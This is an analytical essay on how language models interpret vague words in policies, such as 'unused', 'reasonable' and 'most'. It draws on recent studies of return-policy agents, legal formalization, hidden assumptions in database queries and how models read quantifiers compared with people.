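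The six rewordings were supposed to preserve the meaning, so they didn't test what happens when "a 23 kg suitcase" becomes "a suitcase of about 20 kilos". Small errors in extraction can have large effects. In one tax case, a model copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, and the $200 error changed the final result by $1,956.

### Whether the vagueness has only moved

One objection is that a definition only moves the vagueness to the extraction step. Before code can compare a number with 12 or 30, a model has to turn the employee's "about a year" into a number, and the phrase is still vague at that point. The precise formula may then make the result look more certain than it is.

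Results from a system for Dutch bankruptcy law partly support the objection. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) formalizes a law that lets the administrator of a bankrupt company undo deals that harmed its creditors. Code compares the dates and combines the conditions, while language models judge the vague parts, such as whether the debtor knew or should have known that a deal would cause harm. On ten cases, the three models scored 0.82 to 0.89 for judging whether a deal was voluntary, but only 0.10 to 0.25 for judging what the debtor knew or should have known. These are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and misses. The models reached the right verdict in six or seven of the ten cases, most of which came from a journal that selects legally noteworthy disputes.

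Defenders of the design can argue that it makes the vagueness visible. In one of the Dutch cases, a model's explanation placed a 2005 deal within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. The code compared the two dates and correctly did not presume knowledge on that basis. The verdict was still wrong because the model had also labeled knowledge as unproven, while the court treated it as established. Boven and colleagues could tell the two errors apart because they had the model's explanations as well as its true-or-false answers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) makes the same distinction. A system can certify that a computation follows from the rules, but reasonable people may still disagree about the premises.

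The reply holds only if the log stores the employee's original words next to the number. An entry of "tenureMonths = 12" looks the same whether the employee wrote "exactly a year" or "about a year". With the original words, an auditor can find every "about a year" and count how many decisions depended on it. AWS's tool also has several models translate each message and compares the results, which can expose a disagreement before anyone acts on the answer.

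A program can also leave a vague term open. *XAI-LAW* (2026) does this for the line between robbery and snatch theft, which can depend on how closely the stolen object clung to the victim's body. The program lists several levels of closeness and works out a result for each. A photograph showing a gap between a handbag and the victim's waist then rules out some of those levels. A shop could run its return rule on 28, 30 and 33 days in the same way and see that the outcome depends on which number "about a month" stands for.

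Interpretation also happens earlier, when somebody writes the rule. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine leading models formalize ten provisions of EU law. They compared the 304 pairs of versions that had enough structure in common, and about half of the pairs gave opposite answers in at least one possible case. One such case concerned a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. Four models' versions of the AI Act prohibited it and four allowed it, because the versions differed on whether the exception for law enforcement requires lawfully acquired data. European Commission guidelines and civil-society groups also differ on this clause.

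Vernie and Grabmair use a solver to find cases on which two versions of a rule disagree, then use a language model to turn those cases into short stories for a legal expert. A company could do this with two drafts of its leave rule. If one draft said "at least 12 months" and the other "more than 12", the solver would return the case of an employee with exactly 12 months. It wouldn't find a mistake that both drafts shared.

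### Precise rules and flexible standards

Legal scholars describe a similar choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because its content is fixed before anyone drives, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards what it means. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. A shop with thousands of returns a month would soon recover the cost of writing a definition, but might never recover it for a rare kind of dispute. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026) warns that fixed rules can improve a model's results on some types of task and worsen them on others, so a company should use them only where its policy is explicit enough.

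Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. The shop could decide in advance on either a single conversion or a long table with different values for "about a month", "just over a month" and "a good month". The table would follow ordinary usage more closely, but it couldn't separate a customer at 28 days from one at 33 if both wrote "about a month".

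Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them. That favours publishing what the policy's own words mean. If the shop announces that "unused" means "with tags attached", customers will leave the tags on. But if it publishes how it interprets customers' words, late customers will learn which phrase gets them a refund.

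## Leaving doubtful cases to people

Some returns will fit a shop's definitions badly, however carefully it writes them. If "unused" means "with tags attached", the shop must accept scuffed boots that still have their tags and refuse an unworn pair without them. The policy probably also contains vague words that nobody has defined. Some researchers argue that a language model often shouldn't decide what such words cover.

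Their argument applies better to a vague rule than to a vague report. If a customer says they bought something "about a month ago", an employee has no more authority than a model to decide the actual date. But the shop does have to decide whether boots worn once on a carpet count as "unused", and the dispute is about who should make that decision.

### The argument against forcing a verdict

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They define ambiguity collapse as a large language model settling on one interpretation of a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people usually negotiate and justify meanings. Their account includes vague words, and they note that a definition can pick out one sense of a word and still leave its boundary vague. For example, a platform can specify which kinds of harm its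 content policy covers without settling how harmful a post must be before moderators remove it.

People and institutions also decide what vague words mean every day. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because they are cheap to use and always available, so any habit in how they interpret words affects a very large number of decisions. They also suspect that people are readier to accept a model's polished answer as final than a colleague's. A model's answer usually has none of the safeguards of a court ruling on a word's meaning, which follows a known procedure, includes reasons and can be appealed.

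One harm Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe is a shift in who has the authority to interpret. In *Snell*, a US insurance case, the dispute depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to ChatGPT, which answered yes to some prompts and no to others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the assumption that there is one correct answer for a model to find, whereas critics usually complain that such answers are unreliable. A judge would normally compare definitions, weigh the consequences and defend a choice between them, but relying on a model's answer gives that choice to the company that trained it. *Snell* is a mild example because Newsom described his experiment in a published opinion that anyone could criticise, while an insurer that used a model to refuse the same claim would probably not publish its prompts.

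A forced verdict can also end useful deliberation. Before US law school rankings became dominant, applicants had to work out what "best" meant to them by visiting schools and reading about their aims. A ranking let them skip that work, and so does a model that names the best school. Gur-Arieh and colleagues find a case for vagueness even in traffic law, where Kaplow's 55-mile-an-hour limit seemed to show clearly that exact rules work. They cite the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin on "shared space" streets, which have fewer markings and signals. There is evidence that drivers on these streets slow down and have fewer accidents because they have to watch the people around them. Deliberation could help a shop too, since an employee who puzzles over the scuffed boots may realise that tags are a poor test of wear.

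A verdict may also hide a value choice. A hiring manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" candidate could care most about productivity, leadership or getting on with the team. The model may rely on some other sign of quality, and the manager may mistake its answer for an objective assessment. Even a more factual-sounding word like "unused" involves a value choice, because the amount of wear it allows determines whether the customer or the shop pays when someone tries boots on and changes their mind.

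Finally, a yes-or-no answer can hide doubt. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to check its library catalogue for books that state law prohibited for depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no doesn't show that. Older software has the same problem. The US tax authority's online assistant asks taxpayers whether an expense was "necessary" and accepts only yes or no, so people may rely on its answer and learn later that courts disagree.

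These examples show possible harms but not how often they occur. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful, and they object only when a harm follows. They would worry more if every model gave the same verdict on a contested word, because the consensus would hide the fact that anyone had made a choice. Their claim is about who may decide, so evidence that models are accurate can't refute it.

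Someone could accept that claim for "landscaping" in court but reject it for "unused" boots. The shop wrote its own policy, and if it can let an employee interpret "unused", it can presumably let a model do so. But it should at least know which interpretation it has left to the model, and that depends on whether a model applies a vague rule consistently.

### How agents applied Amazon's return policy

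In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) tested this on returns. They used GPT-4.1 to find ambiguities in Amazon's published return policy, and two experts checked the results. One clause allows most products to be returned within 30 days of delivery if they are in original or unused condition, but doesn't define that condition. Another requires tags, hygiene seals and original packaging, but doesn't specify whether a missing item rules out the refund or only reduces it.

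The researchers built 40 tasks around these ambiguities. In one, a customer wants to return three items that arrived 11 days ago: headphones tested for about two hours, a wall adapter used once and an unopened laptop cover. Amazon has already warned the customer about returning too much. The return is within the 30-day limit, so the outcome depends on what counts as "unused" and what counts as abuse of the returns service.

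Combining each task with 10 customer personas gave 400 scenarios. GPT-4o-mini played the customer, and GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120b each played the agent in all 400. A conversation could end in one of seven ways: a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a refusal, a replacement, a referral to a human agent, or the customer giving up.

All four agents reached the same outcome in 4.2% of the scenarios. In 82.4% some but not all agreed, and in 13.3% each reached a different outcome. Agents would probably agree more often on ordinary returns, because the researchers chose tasks partly for how unstable a model's answers were. In a trial of 60 candidate tasks, one model repeated each task three times and changed its answer on 35. The researchers kept those 35 and only five of the 25 stable ones.

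Four agents are also less likely to all agree than two are. On a subset of 98 scenarios, GPT-4.1 matched Qwen3.6-35B 41.7% of the time but matched GPT-5 only 21.1% of the time. Two agents picking outcomes at random, in the proportions found across all four models, would match about 20% of the time, so GPT-4.1's decisions on these scenarios are almost no help in predicting GPT-5's.

The models often disagreed with themselves too. Borkakoty and colleagues ran each one three times on the 98 scenarios and calculated how often two runs ended the same way:

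| Type of ambiguity | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Qwen3.6-35B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague term | 66.7% | 33.3% | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| Unclear list of requirements | 60.0% | 35.3% | 46.3% | 31.7% |
| Missing information | 80.0% | 25.6% | 47.9% | 23.3% |
| Missing condition or consequence | 64.7% | 31.2% | 30.3% | 20.0% |
| Meaning that depends on context | 75.9% | 42.6% | 52.4% | 33.3% |
| All | 69.5% | 34.2% | 46.7% | 28.6% |

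The choice of model mattered more than the type of ambiguity. Most differences between the rows are too small to interpret, since the margins of error are 11 to 14 points for the larger groups, and only two tasks cover meanings that depend on context. The types also overlap, since the average task contained about three of them, and 85% of tasks included a vague term.

Some of the instability came from the simulated customer, who phrased things differently from run to run, and from overlapping outcome labels, rather than from the agents' reading of the policy. In a sample record from the study, an agent refunds one of three items and labels the result a full refund, which another agent might have called partial. The researchers also ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 100 airline scenarios with a policy based on Ryanair's. GPT-5's outcome varied across three runs in 46 scenarios, but in 23 once the researchers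 merged labels that meant nearly the same thing. GPT-4.1's outcome varied in 16. The two models chose different resolutions in 47% of the scenarios, so a shop could get steady decisions from GPT-4.1 even though another model would have decided many cases differently.

In all four models, agents given a "direct" persona refused the most requests and those given a "very helpful" persona refused the fewest. This is partly by design, since the direct agent had to apply the policy strictly and the very helpful one could bend small rules. Simulated customers with more extraverted or neurotic personalities got more favourable results and agreeable customers got less favourable ones, but these correlations were tiny, at 0.11 or below. Refusal rates for women and men were almost identical.

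Agents referred 16% of the cases to a person, and customers gave up in 8%. In the remaining three quarters, the agent decided the case itself, even though the researchers had designed it to have no single correct answer. Agents had instructions to collect the relevant facts before deciding, so the 16% mostly reflects their default behaviour. The referral rate might be much higher if a shop told its agents to refer any case that depended on an undefined word.

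### What counts as a mistake

Three human experts read 10 of the tasks alongside the policy and marked every outcome that an agent might plausibly choose. The tasks had 4.1 plausible outcomes on average, and the experts marked exactly the same set only 10% of the time. The average overlap between two experts, measured as the number of outcomes both marked divided by the number either marked, was 0.46.

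Borkakoty and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity lies in the tasks rather than the models. That seems right, but two employees could mark different sets of outcomes as plausible and still both grant a full refund. The researchers have not yet compared the agents with customer-service staff deciding the same returns, and staff might agree with each other more than the models did.

When a task has four defensible outcomes, a refund isn't an error just because someone else would have refused it. An agent can still make other errors, such as misreading the order, inventing a policy clause, or promising a refund in the conversation and then recording a refusal. Inconsistency is also a fault, even when each decision is defensible. If two customers return identical headphones after two hours' use and only one gets a refund, the other has a fair complaint.

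Disagreement among people also makes small differences in the study's quality scores weak evidence. A GPT-5.4 judge rated how well each agent followed the policy, from 1 to 5. When the researchers added text that resolved the ambiguities, the score rose by 0.26 points, which suggests that some doubtful cases need a clearer policy more than they need a reviewer. Final decisions scored lower than the conversations that led to them, with the largest drop, 0.29 points, on unclear lists of requirements. But when pairs of human experts rated conversations on similar scales to calibrate the judge, they gave the same score only 23% of the time, which is no better than chance given the spread of their ratings.

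### "Reasonable", "recent" and "medically necessary"

When a vague word calls for an amount, researchers can compare models' answers with people's even if there is no correct answer. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) did this for "reasonable", perhaps the most common vague word in law. They asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025, and about 250 people, what amount would be reasonable in 25 legal situations. One question was how many weeks a customer may take to return a product bought online when the warranty sets no limit. They asked another 250 people for the ideal amount instead. Each model answered every question 20 times, with no further context and no explanation.

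The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's, but some of the medians were far apart:

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
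| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues see signs that the models favour governments and companies, though they didn't design the questions to test for this. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men and of white, older and more educated people. The gap on detention, by contrast, is large enough to change the outcome of almost any rule that depended on it.

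On most questions, the models also varied much less than people did. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, they almost always answered 24 hours. For the online purchase, answers typically differed from the median by one week among models and two weeks among people. There were exceptions, such as immigrant detention, where the models varied far more than people. The landlord result shows how a model can turn a flexible standard into a fixed rule. A 24-hour rule may be a good one, and tenants would at least know how much notice to expect, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that no legislature or court would have chosen it.

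In database work, the user may never learn that the model has chosen a cutoff. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a test of models that write database queries, includes requests for "elderly people" with no age limit and "recent transactions" with no time frame. To run such a query, the model has to supply a number. Unless the user reads the code or the response includes the cutoff, they won't know whether "recent" meant a week or a year.

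Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, measured how often models report related choices. Their 204 tests involved questions such as whether a cutoff includes the value itself, or whether to count rows or distinct people. The prompt told four models to state any important assumption and to supply queries for other interpretations. Even when the models could compute both interpretations correctly, GPT-6 Luna returned both only 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 58% of the time, with the other two in between. Across all tests, the models mentioned that there was a choice 38% to 70% of the time.

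When the researchers asked directly for an interpretation that a model had left out, the model computed it correctly in 72% to 94% of cases, so it usually had the ability to include it. This is firmer evidence of hidden choices than the hiring example, although each test had only two main interpretations, while "recent" can mean any of a range of periods. It also suggests a way to let people decide without making them handle the whole case. The model can run the query for the past week and the past month, show both results and let the user choose.

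Some health regulators already require a vague judgment to be made case by case. Before paying for certain treatments, US insurers decide whether they are "medically necessary", increasingly by using automated rules. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) explains that the agency overseeing Medicare Advantage, public health insurance run through private companies, requires insurers to base this decision on the individual patient's circumstances. The agency's guidance allows algorithms to assist with that assessment but not to replace it.

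A company can't decide which judgments to leave to people just by searching its policy for vague words, because models can agree closely on one vague phrase and very little on another. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports how closely models agreed when they applied selection criteria to research papers. On whether something was an "important part of the study", agreement was 0.876, where 1 is complete agreement. On a criterion for papers that mention a topic but "do not fully or partly focus on it", it was 0.259. The papers being screened also affect these figures. Agreement as low as 0.259 shows that the result depends on which model a company uses, though even high agreement doesn't prove that the models drew the line in the right place.

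### Whether people do any better

Employees and judges can be inconsistent too. In one experiment, 61 US federal judges had to decide which of two states' laws applied to a car accident. Some applied an exact rule, which selected the state where the accident happened. Others applied a standard, which selected the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Precedent indicated that this was the state where both parties lived. The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), and it chose correctly every time. In their earlier *Judge AI* (2026), legally irrelevant sympathy for one of the parties influenced human judges but not the models.

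Posner and Saran partly defend the judges. A standard gives judges discretion, so one who departs from the expected answer may be using it properly. Some legal scholars also believe that such departures help the law develop and win public acceptance. This defence doesn't cover the judges who had the exact rule. Every version of the case had a correct answer by design, so GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can follow settled law, but is little evidence of how it would handle a doubtful question, such as whether a trampoline counts as landscaping.

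Evidence from medicine supports the complaint that people are slow. Systems that match cancer patients to drug trials leave 20% to 25% of patients for manual review, according to *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026). The paper also cites a finding that, after processing delays of 48 hours, 20% of patients had started another treatment before anyone told them about a trial.

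Kern's system emails the doctor in charge of the trial as soon as it finds a doubtful case, then reclassifies the patient using the reply. In a test on 90 invented patients, it identified every doubtful case. Kern followed up six of them, and the doctor's reply settled four. Five human reviewers took an average of 9.8 minutes to classify 30 of the patients without the system, or about 20 seconds per patient, and got 96.7% right. This suggests that much of the delay in human review comes from waiting for someone to look at the case, and a prompt email can shorten that wait.

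The reviewers also agreed closely with each other, unlike the experts who marked outcomes for Amazon returns. But Kern's criteria were exact, such as an age from 18 to 80, and "ambiguous" meant that a test result was missing or unclear. Asking a doctor can fill in a missing result, but it can't define the boundary of "medically necessary". People seem to be most consistent when the criteria are exact, which is also when a program can do the job. So a shop that sends its vaguest cases to employees shouldn't expect more consistent decisions from them.

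An organisation that leaves doubtful cases to people can expect a decision that somebody has to defend. Borkakoty and colleagues list the safeguards organisations use when staff interpret unclear rules, including escalation, audits and precedent. With these safeguards, the customer with the carpet boots can learn why the shop refused and ask a manager to review the decision. An employee who clicks "refuse" after 20 seconds and records no reason provides none of this, so there is little reason to prefer that employee to a model.

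Recording reasons takes time, and *Act or Escalate?* (2026) points out that an agent has to weigh that time against the harm a wrong decision could do. The time is better spent if the shop applies the same answer to the next hundred pairs worn once on a carpet, which adds another definition to its policy.

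## Whether models read "few", "many" and "most" as people do

If a contractor reports finishing "most of" a job and the contract pays out at 75%, the decision to pay depends on what share of the work people mean by "most". Estimating the chance that the work has reached 75%, writing a fair definition and spotting doubtful cases all require knowing this. Researchers have tested language models on such quantifiers since at least 2023. Newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly rank the words in the right order, but they still differ from people in the amounts they attach to each word.

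### Ways of measuring a quantifier

Some researchers show people or a model a sentence such as "some apples are red" and ask what percentage it suggests. Others give an amount, such as 234 yellow balls out of 500, and ask whether "many" of the balls are yellow. Researchers who use pictures often ask for a rating instead, such as how accurately "there are many apples" describes a photograph.

Giving the model a word and asking for the amount is closest to what a policy requires, because the contractor supplies "most" and the model has to work out the share. The other methods measure how well a word fits a known amount, much as a membership curve does. Converting those measurements into a range of likely amounts requires Bayes' rule and a prior.

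The number that a word like "many" suggests also depends on what is being counted. Wong and colleagues, whose system translated "only a few" as three or fewer, point out that "many mugs" on a table suggests a very different number from "many grains of sand". Most of the tests below avoid this problem by asking about shares of a total or using simple objects, so they show little about how a model would read "many complaints" in a particular business.

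### QuRe and the pragmatic step in PRESQUE

*Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2023) introduces QuRe, a dataset built from 744 Wikipedia sentences containing percentages. Annotators replaced a percentage in each sentence with one of 15 quantifiers, so that a neighbourhood's "4% Hispanic" became "few Hispanic". Three people annotated each sentence, and the majority choice became the official answer. On average, "few" stood for 7%, "some" for 22% and "most" for 69%. The annotators often chose different words. Their agreement score was 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

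The researchers also asked 25 people what percentages they associated with the words. Common answers for "few" ranged from 10% to 30%, above the 7% average from Wikipedia, perhaps because lists of populations and ingredients contain many small percentages. A company applying a rule with a 10% limit could therefore get different results depending on which measurement it used.

PRESQUE, the method that Li and colleagues tested on this data, uses language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest approach measures how strongly "some kites are made of plastic" supports "10% of kites are made of plastic", then 20%, and so on. This literal reading can give badly wrong answers because "some" is logically compatible with high percentages. For the kites, it gave a range of 80% to 100%.

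PRESQUE adds pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker meant from the words they chose. It reverses the two sentences to estimate how likely a speaker who knew the percentage would be to pick each quantifier. It then combines this estimate with a prior using Bayes' rule, as in the earlier calculation for "about a month".

If 90% of kites were plastic, the speaker would have had better words than "some", such as "most", so hearing "some" makes 90% less likely. At 30%, "some" is one of the best choices. Accounting for the speaker's choice of words changed the range for the kites to 10% to 50%, which 62% of the human judges preferred to the literal range. The prior comes from the model's own readings of all the quantifiers, weighted by how common each word is in English.

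With the best model, PRESQUE raised the overlap between predicted and annotated ranges from 21.7 to 26.3 on a scale of 100, a gain of about 20%. But its single best guess fell within the annotated range only 25.1% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the literal reading and 7.9% for random guesses. Some of the misses were probably small, since an annotated range could be as narrow as five points.

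In half the sentences, only the quantifier indicated the percentage, as when a contractor says "most of it". For these, the pragmatic step helped the model find a more sensible range, raising the overlap from 18.2 to 25.6. The best guess was right 21.4% of the time with or without the step. The better range is useful because an estimate of the crossing probability depends on the whole range, although the overlap was still low.

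### FRoG and the hidden percentage

*FRoG* (Li, Sun and Liu, 2024) used QuRe's averages to test larger models on 2,044 mathematical word problems, each with one percentage hidden. The model sees the problem with its solution and must choose the quantifier closest to the missing figure. In one example, an employee's pay falls by 8%, then by 14%, then by a hidden amount, for a total cut of 35.12%. The model has to calculate that the last cut was about 18% and choose between "few", "some", "tiny amount" and "small amount". The correct answer is "small amount", because its average in QuRe is also 18%.

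Most models scored between 15% and 30%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. In eight of the 15 model families, accuracy fell at some point as the models got larger. *FRoG* also includes a version with percentages as the options. Accuracy was lower with words than with percentages, by an average of 6.8 points for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 16.9 points for larger models. Larger models tended to be better at the calculation, so their accuracy could fall further when the answer also depended on the meaning of a word.

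An earlier paper, *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2023), also found that larger models did worse on words like "most", even though they were better at telling such words apart from words like "few".

*FRoG* is weaker evidence that models misunderstand these words than its low scores suggest. It counts "some" as wrong for a cut of 18%, but many people would accept the word there, since the percentages that QuRe's annotators called "some" averaged 22% with a standard deviation of 18 points. The scores do show that skill at arithmetic doesn't make a model choose the same words as the average person, at least among models from 2023 and 2024.

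### "Many" compared with "more than half"

Language models learn words from how people use them, so one might expect them to do better on "many", whose meaning depends on usage, than on "more than half", which requires a calculation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?* with yes-or-no questions like the one about the yellow balls, varying the total number of objects from 10 to 1,000. They put the same questions to 400 people, 100 for each of four expressions, and to 15 models, including GPT-4o.

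For both people and models, the researchers set the cutoff for "many" at the lowest share of yellow items at which most answers to "Are many yellow?" were yes. For "few", they used the highest share at which most answers were yes. This gives one cutoff per word. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* (Sarafoglou, Giacobello and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that separates the cutoff from the vagueness around it and from careless answers.

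Zhang and colleagues concluded that models were closer to people on the exact expressions than on the vague ones. Their averages for each type of model support this only for OpenAI's GPT models. The table shows how many percentage points the models' cutoffs were from people's.

| Models | "Many" | "More than half" | "Few" | "Less than half" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 16 | 7 | 28 | 17 |
| Other models, instruction-tuned | 16 | 31 | 10 | 21 |
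| Other models, before instruction tuning | 21 | 31 | 16 | 34 |

The averages for the other models include small ones that could barely do the task, which may explain why the exact expressions look so bad. When the researchers also grouped the models by size, the only exceptions to their conclusion were small models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. It is still safest to limit the finding to the GPT models. A 16-point error on "many" would be serious for any rule with a cutoff nearby.

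The researchers also found that people needed about the same share of objects to call them "many" whether there were 20 or 1,000, but several models needed a smaller share as the total rose. They suggest that these models may respond partly to the count itself, treating 200 out of 1,000 as many because 200 is a large number. If a landlord reports that "many" tenants have complained, such a model would accept a smaller share as "many" when the landlord has 900 tenants than when the landlord has 20, while a person would treat the two reports more alike.

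### Photographs and the same word tested three ways

If a customer sends a photograph of a damaged delivery instead of describing it, the model has to judge from the picture how much is damaged. For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people on 1,089 photographs, each showing between 2 and 100 objects of one kind. People used a slider to rate statements such as "There are a lot of apples in the image". As the number of objects rose, they rated "many" and "a lot of" higher and "few" and "a few" lower. The size of the objects affected ratings less than their number did.

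The researchers tested five vision-language models, which take both images and text, in three ways. They measured how likely each model was to produce a statement when describing the amount, asked it to score the statement from 0 to 100, and had it choose the most accurate statement from a list.

On the first test, the best model's probabilities for "many" correlated at 0.52 with people's ratings. Two of the five models hardly distinguished between the words. One of these, Molmo, had a correlation of −0.17 for "many" on this test but 0.28 when it chose from a list. The two strongest models were also inconsistent, accepting "some" for any number of objects when they scored statements but favouring it mainly for small numbers when they chose from a list.

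The models' scores from 0 to 100 were mostly at or near the ends, while people's average ratings changed gradually as objects were added. A company that relied on the models' scores would therefore miss the borderline cases. The models in *VAQUUM* are small by current standards, and newer ones may do better. But a company that tests a model in one format and uses it in another can't assume the results will carry over.

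### Errors of counting and errors of meaning

A model that misuses "many" to describe a picture may have misunderstood the word or miscounted the objects. Miscounting is common. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 10,800 artificial images containing between 1 and 100 apples, butterflies or human figures. When the models chose the number from a list, their accuracy ranged from 16% to 84%, and they tended to undercount large groups. A model that counts 70 damaged boots when there are 100 could choose the wrong quantifier even if it understood the words.

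Fu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the number of objects from the models' internal activity. The early stages of the part that processes images already contained this information. Differences in accuracy between models were mainly associated with the part that produces language.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, examined this gap by training a small model. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 stones on a Go board. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, it never gave the right number, although a simple classifier could recover the exact count from the model's image-processing part. The model could also tell whether a board and a list had the same number of items more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It represented the quantity but couldn't connect it to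 the right number word. The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, along with some errors in perception.

A contractor's written report avoids both problems because the model has nothing to count. Tests with pictures may therefore underestimate how well the same model would read "most of it" in a message.

### Four words in six languages

Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two kinds of error by asking two questions about each picture of mixed black squares and white circles. Participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, then estimated what percentage of the objects were squares. Comparing the word with their estimate, rather than the true percentage, shows how someone uses the word even if they misjudged the picture.

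The researchers tested 240 people, 40 each in English, Greek, Russian, Spanish, Italian and Catalan. The current version of the study covers five models. Two, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, are reasoning models, and the other three are instruction-tuned models that answer without a long chain of reasoning.

In every language except Catalan, people used "a few", "some", "many" and "most" for progressively larger shares. The reasoning models mostly followed the same order, even in Catalan. People used the Catalan equivalents of "a few" and "some" for the same range, so the models didn't reproduce this difference between the languages. Of the instruction-tuned models, only Molmo 2 kept to the order, and only in English. Also in English, half of Gemma 3's uses of "most" were for shares between 50% and 70%, and half its uses of "many" were for shares between 60% and 70%. GPT-4o used "most" for shares well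 below half.

People most often used "most" when they reported a share of 91% to 100%, while the instruction-tuned models most often used it for 51% to 60%. People's figure may be so high partly because the choices didn't include "all" or "almost all", so someone describing 95% had no better word. The same people might mean a lower share by "most" in a message to a shop. But the models had the same four options, so the missing choices don't explain why they differed from people.

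Asking for a percentage doesn't completely remove errors of perception. A model that undercounts will seldom report a share above 90%, so it can't often use "most" in that range, however it interprets the word. The study's statistical tests are less affected by this problem because they compare how the choice of word changes with the reported share. In these tests, the reasoning models differed significantly from people on "many" in five of the six languages, but on "most" in only two. This is encouraging for the contractor's report, but less so for the landlord's.

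### A range that is too narrow

Montero and colleagues also compared the spread of percentages for which people and models used each word. They measured this with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. For "many", the range was 30 percentage points for people and 20 for the instruction-tuned models.

The difference is larger in the comparison with reasoning models, where the middle half of people's uses of "many" ran from 40% to 80% and the models' ran from 30% to 50%. The reasoning models therefore used "many" for lower shares and over a narrower range than people did. (The paper doesn't explain why people's range is 30 points in one comparison and 40 in the other.) GPT-4o's range was not too narrow in Spanish, where the middle half of its uses of "many" ran from 10% to 70%.

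A model with the right average can still make bad decisions if its range is too narrow. Suppose a wholesaler replaces a whole shipment when more than 75% of it is damaged, and a shop reports that "many of the boots" are damaged. In this invented example, the shares people call "many" follow a bell curve centred on 55%, with the middle half between 40% and 70%. The model's curve has the same centre, but its middle half runs only from 45% to 65%.

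The probability that more than 75% of the boots are damaged is then about 0.18 according to people's usage and 0.09 according to the model. If wrongly refusing a replacement costs the wholesaler eight times as much as sending someone to count the boots, a count is worthwhile when this probability exceeds 0.125. The model would therefore refuse without a count, even though nearly one in five shops that send this message would be entitled to a replacement.

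As with the margin for "about a month", the width of the range wouldn't matter if the threshold were at its centre, here 55%. A test that compared only averages would give this model a perfect score.

Some of the narrowness may come from how researchers test models. *Most quantifiers have many meanings* (2024) reports that individuals differ in how they map quantifiers onto numbers, so testing 40 people samples 40 sets of habits. Running one model 40 times is more like asking one person 40 times, and one person might also use "many" over a narrow range without misunderstanding the word. But the wholesaler gets messages from many shops, so its model needs to allow for the variety among them. It could do this by widening its estimates to match data from people, while keeping the same average.

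### How extra thinking changes "some"

Newer tests of "some" give a reason for caution about letting a model think for as long as possible, even though the reasoning models' ordering was better. Suppose a shop refunds a whole order only if every item is damaged, and a customer writes that "some of the boots" arrived damaged. Most people would infer that some were fine, because otherwise the customer would have written "all". Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. Read literally, however, "some" could also mean that every pair was damaged, so the shop might still owe a full refund.

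Models can appear to infer "not all" from "some" without using the sentence that contains the word. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026), Gemma 3 27B matched people's perfect score on such items. But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also got every item right without the sentence containing "some". They evidently defaulted to "not all". A test of quantifiers therefore needs a version without the quantifier, to check that the word affects the answer.

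Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, avoided part of this problem by comparing each model with itself at different amounts of thinking. They tested 40 open and seven closed reasoning models. One item asks whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all of them do. In 30 of the 40 open models, more thinking made the model read "some", "or" or both more literally. The share of answers that treated "some" as implying "not all" fell by 51 percentage points in Qwen3-32B, and by 21 points in GPT-5 when reasoning effort was raised from minimal to high.

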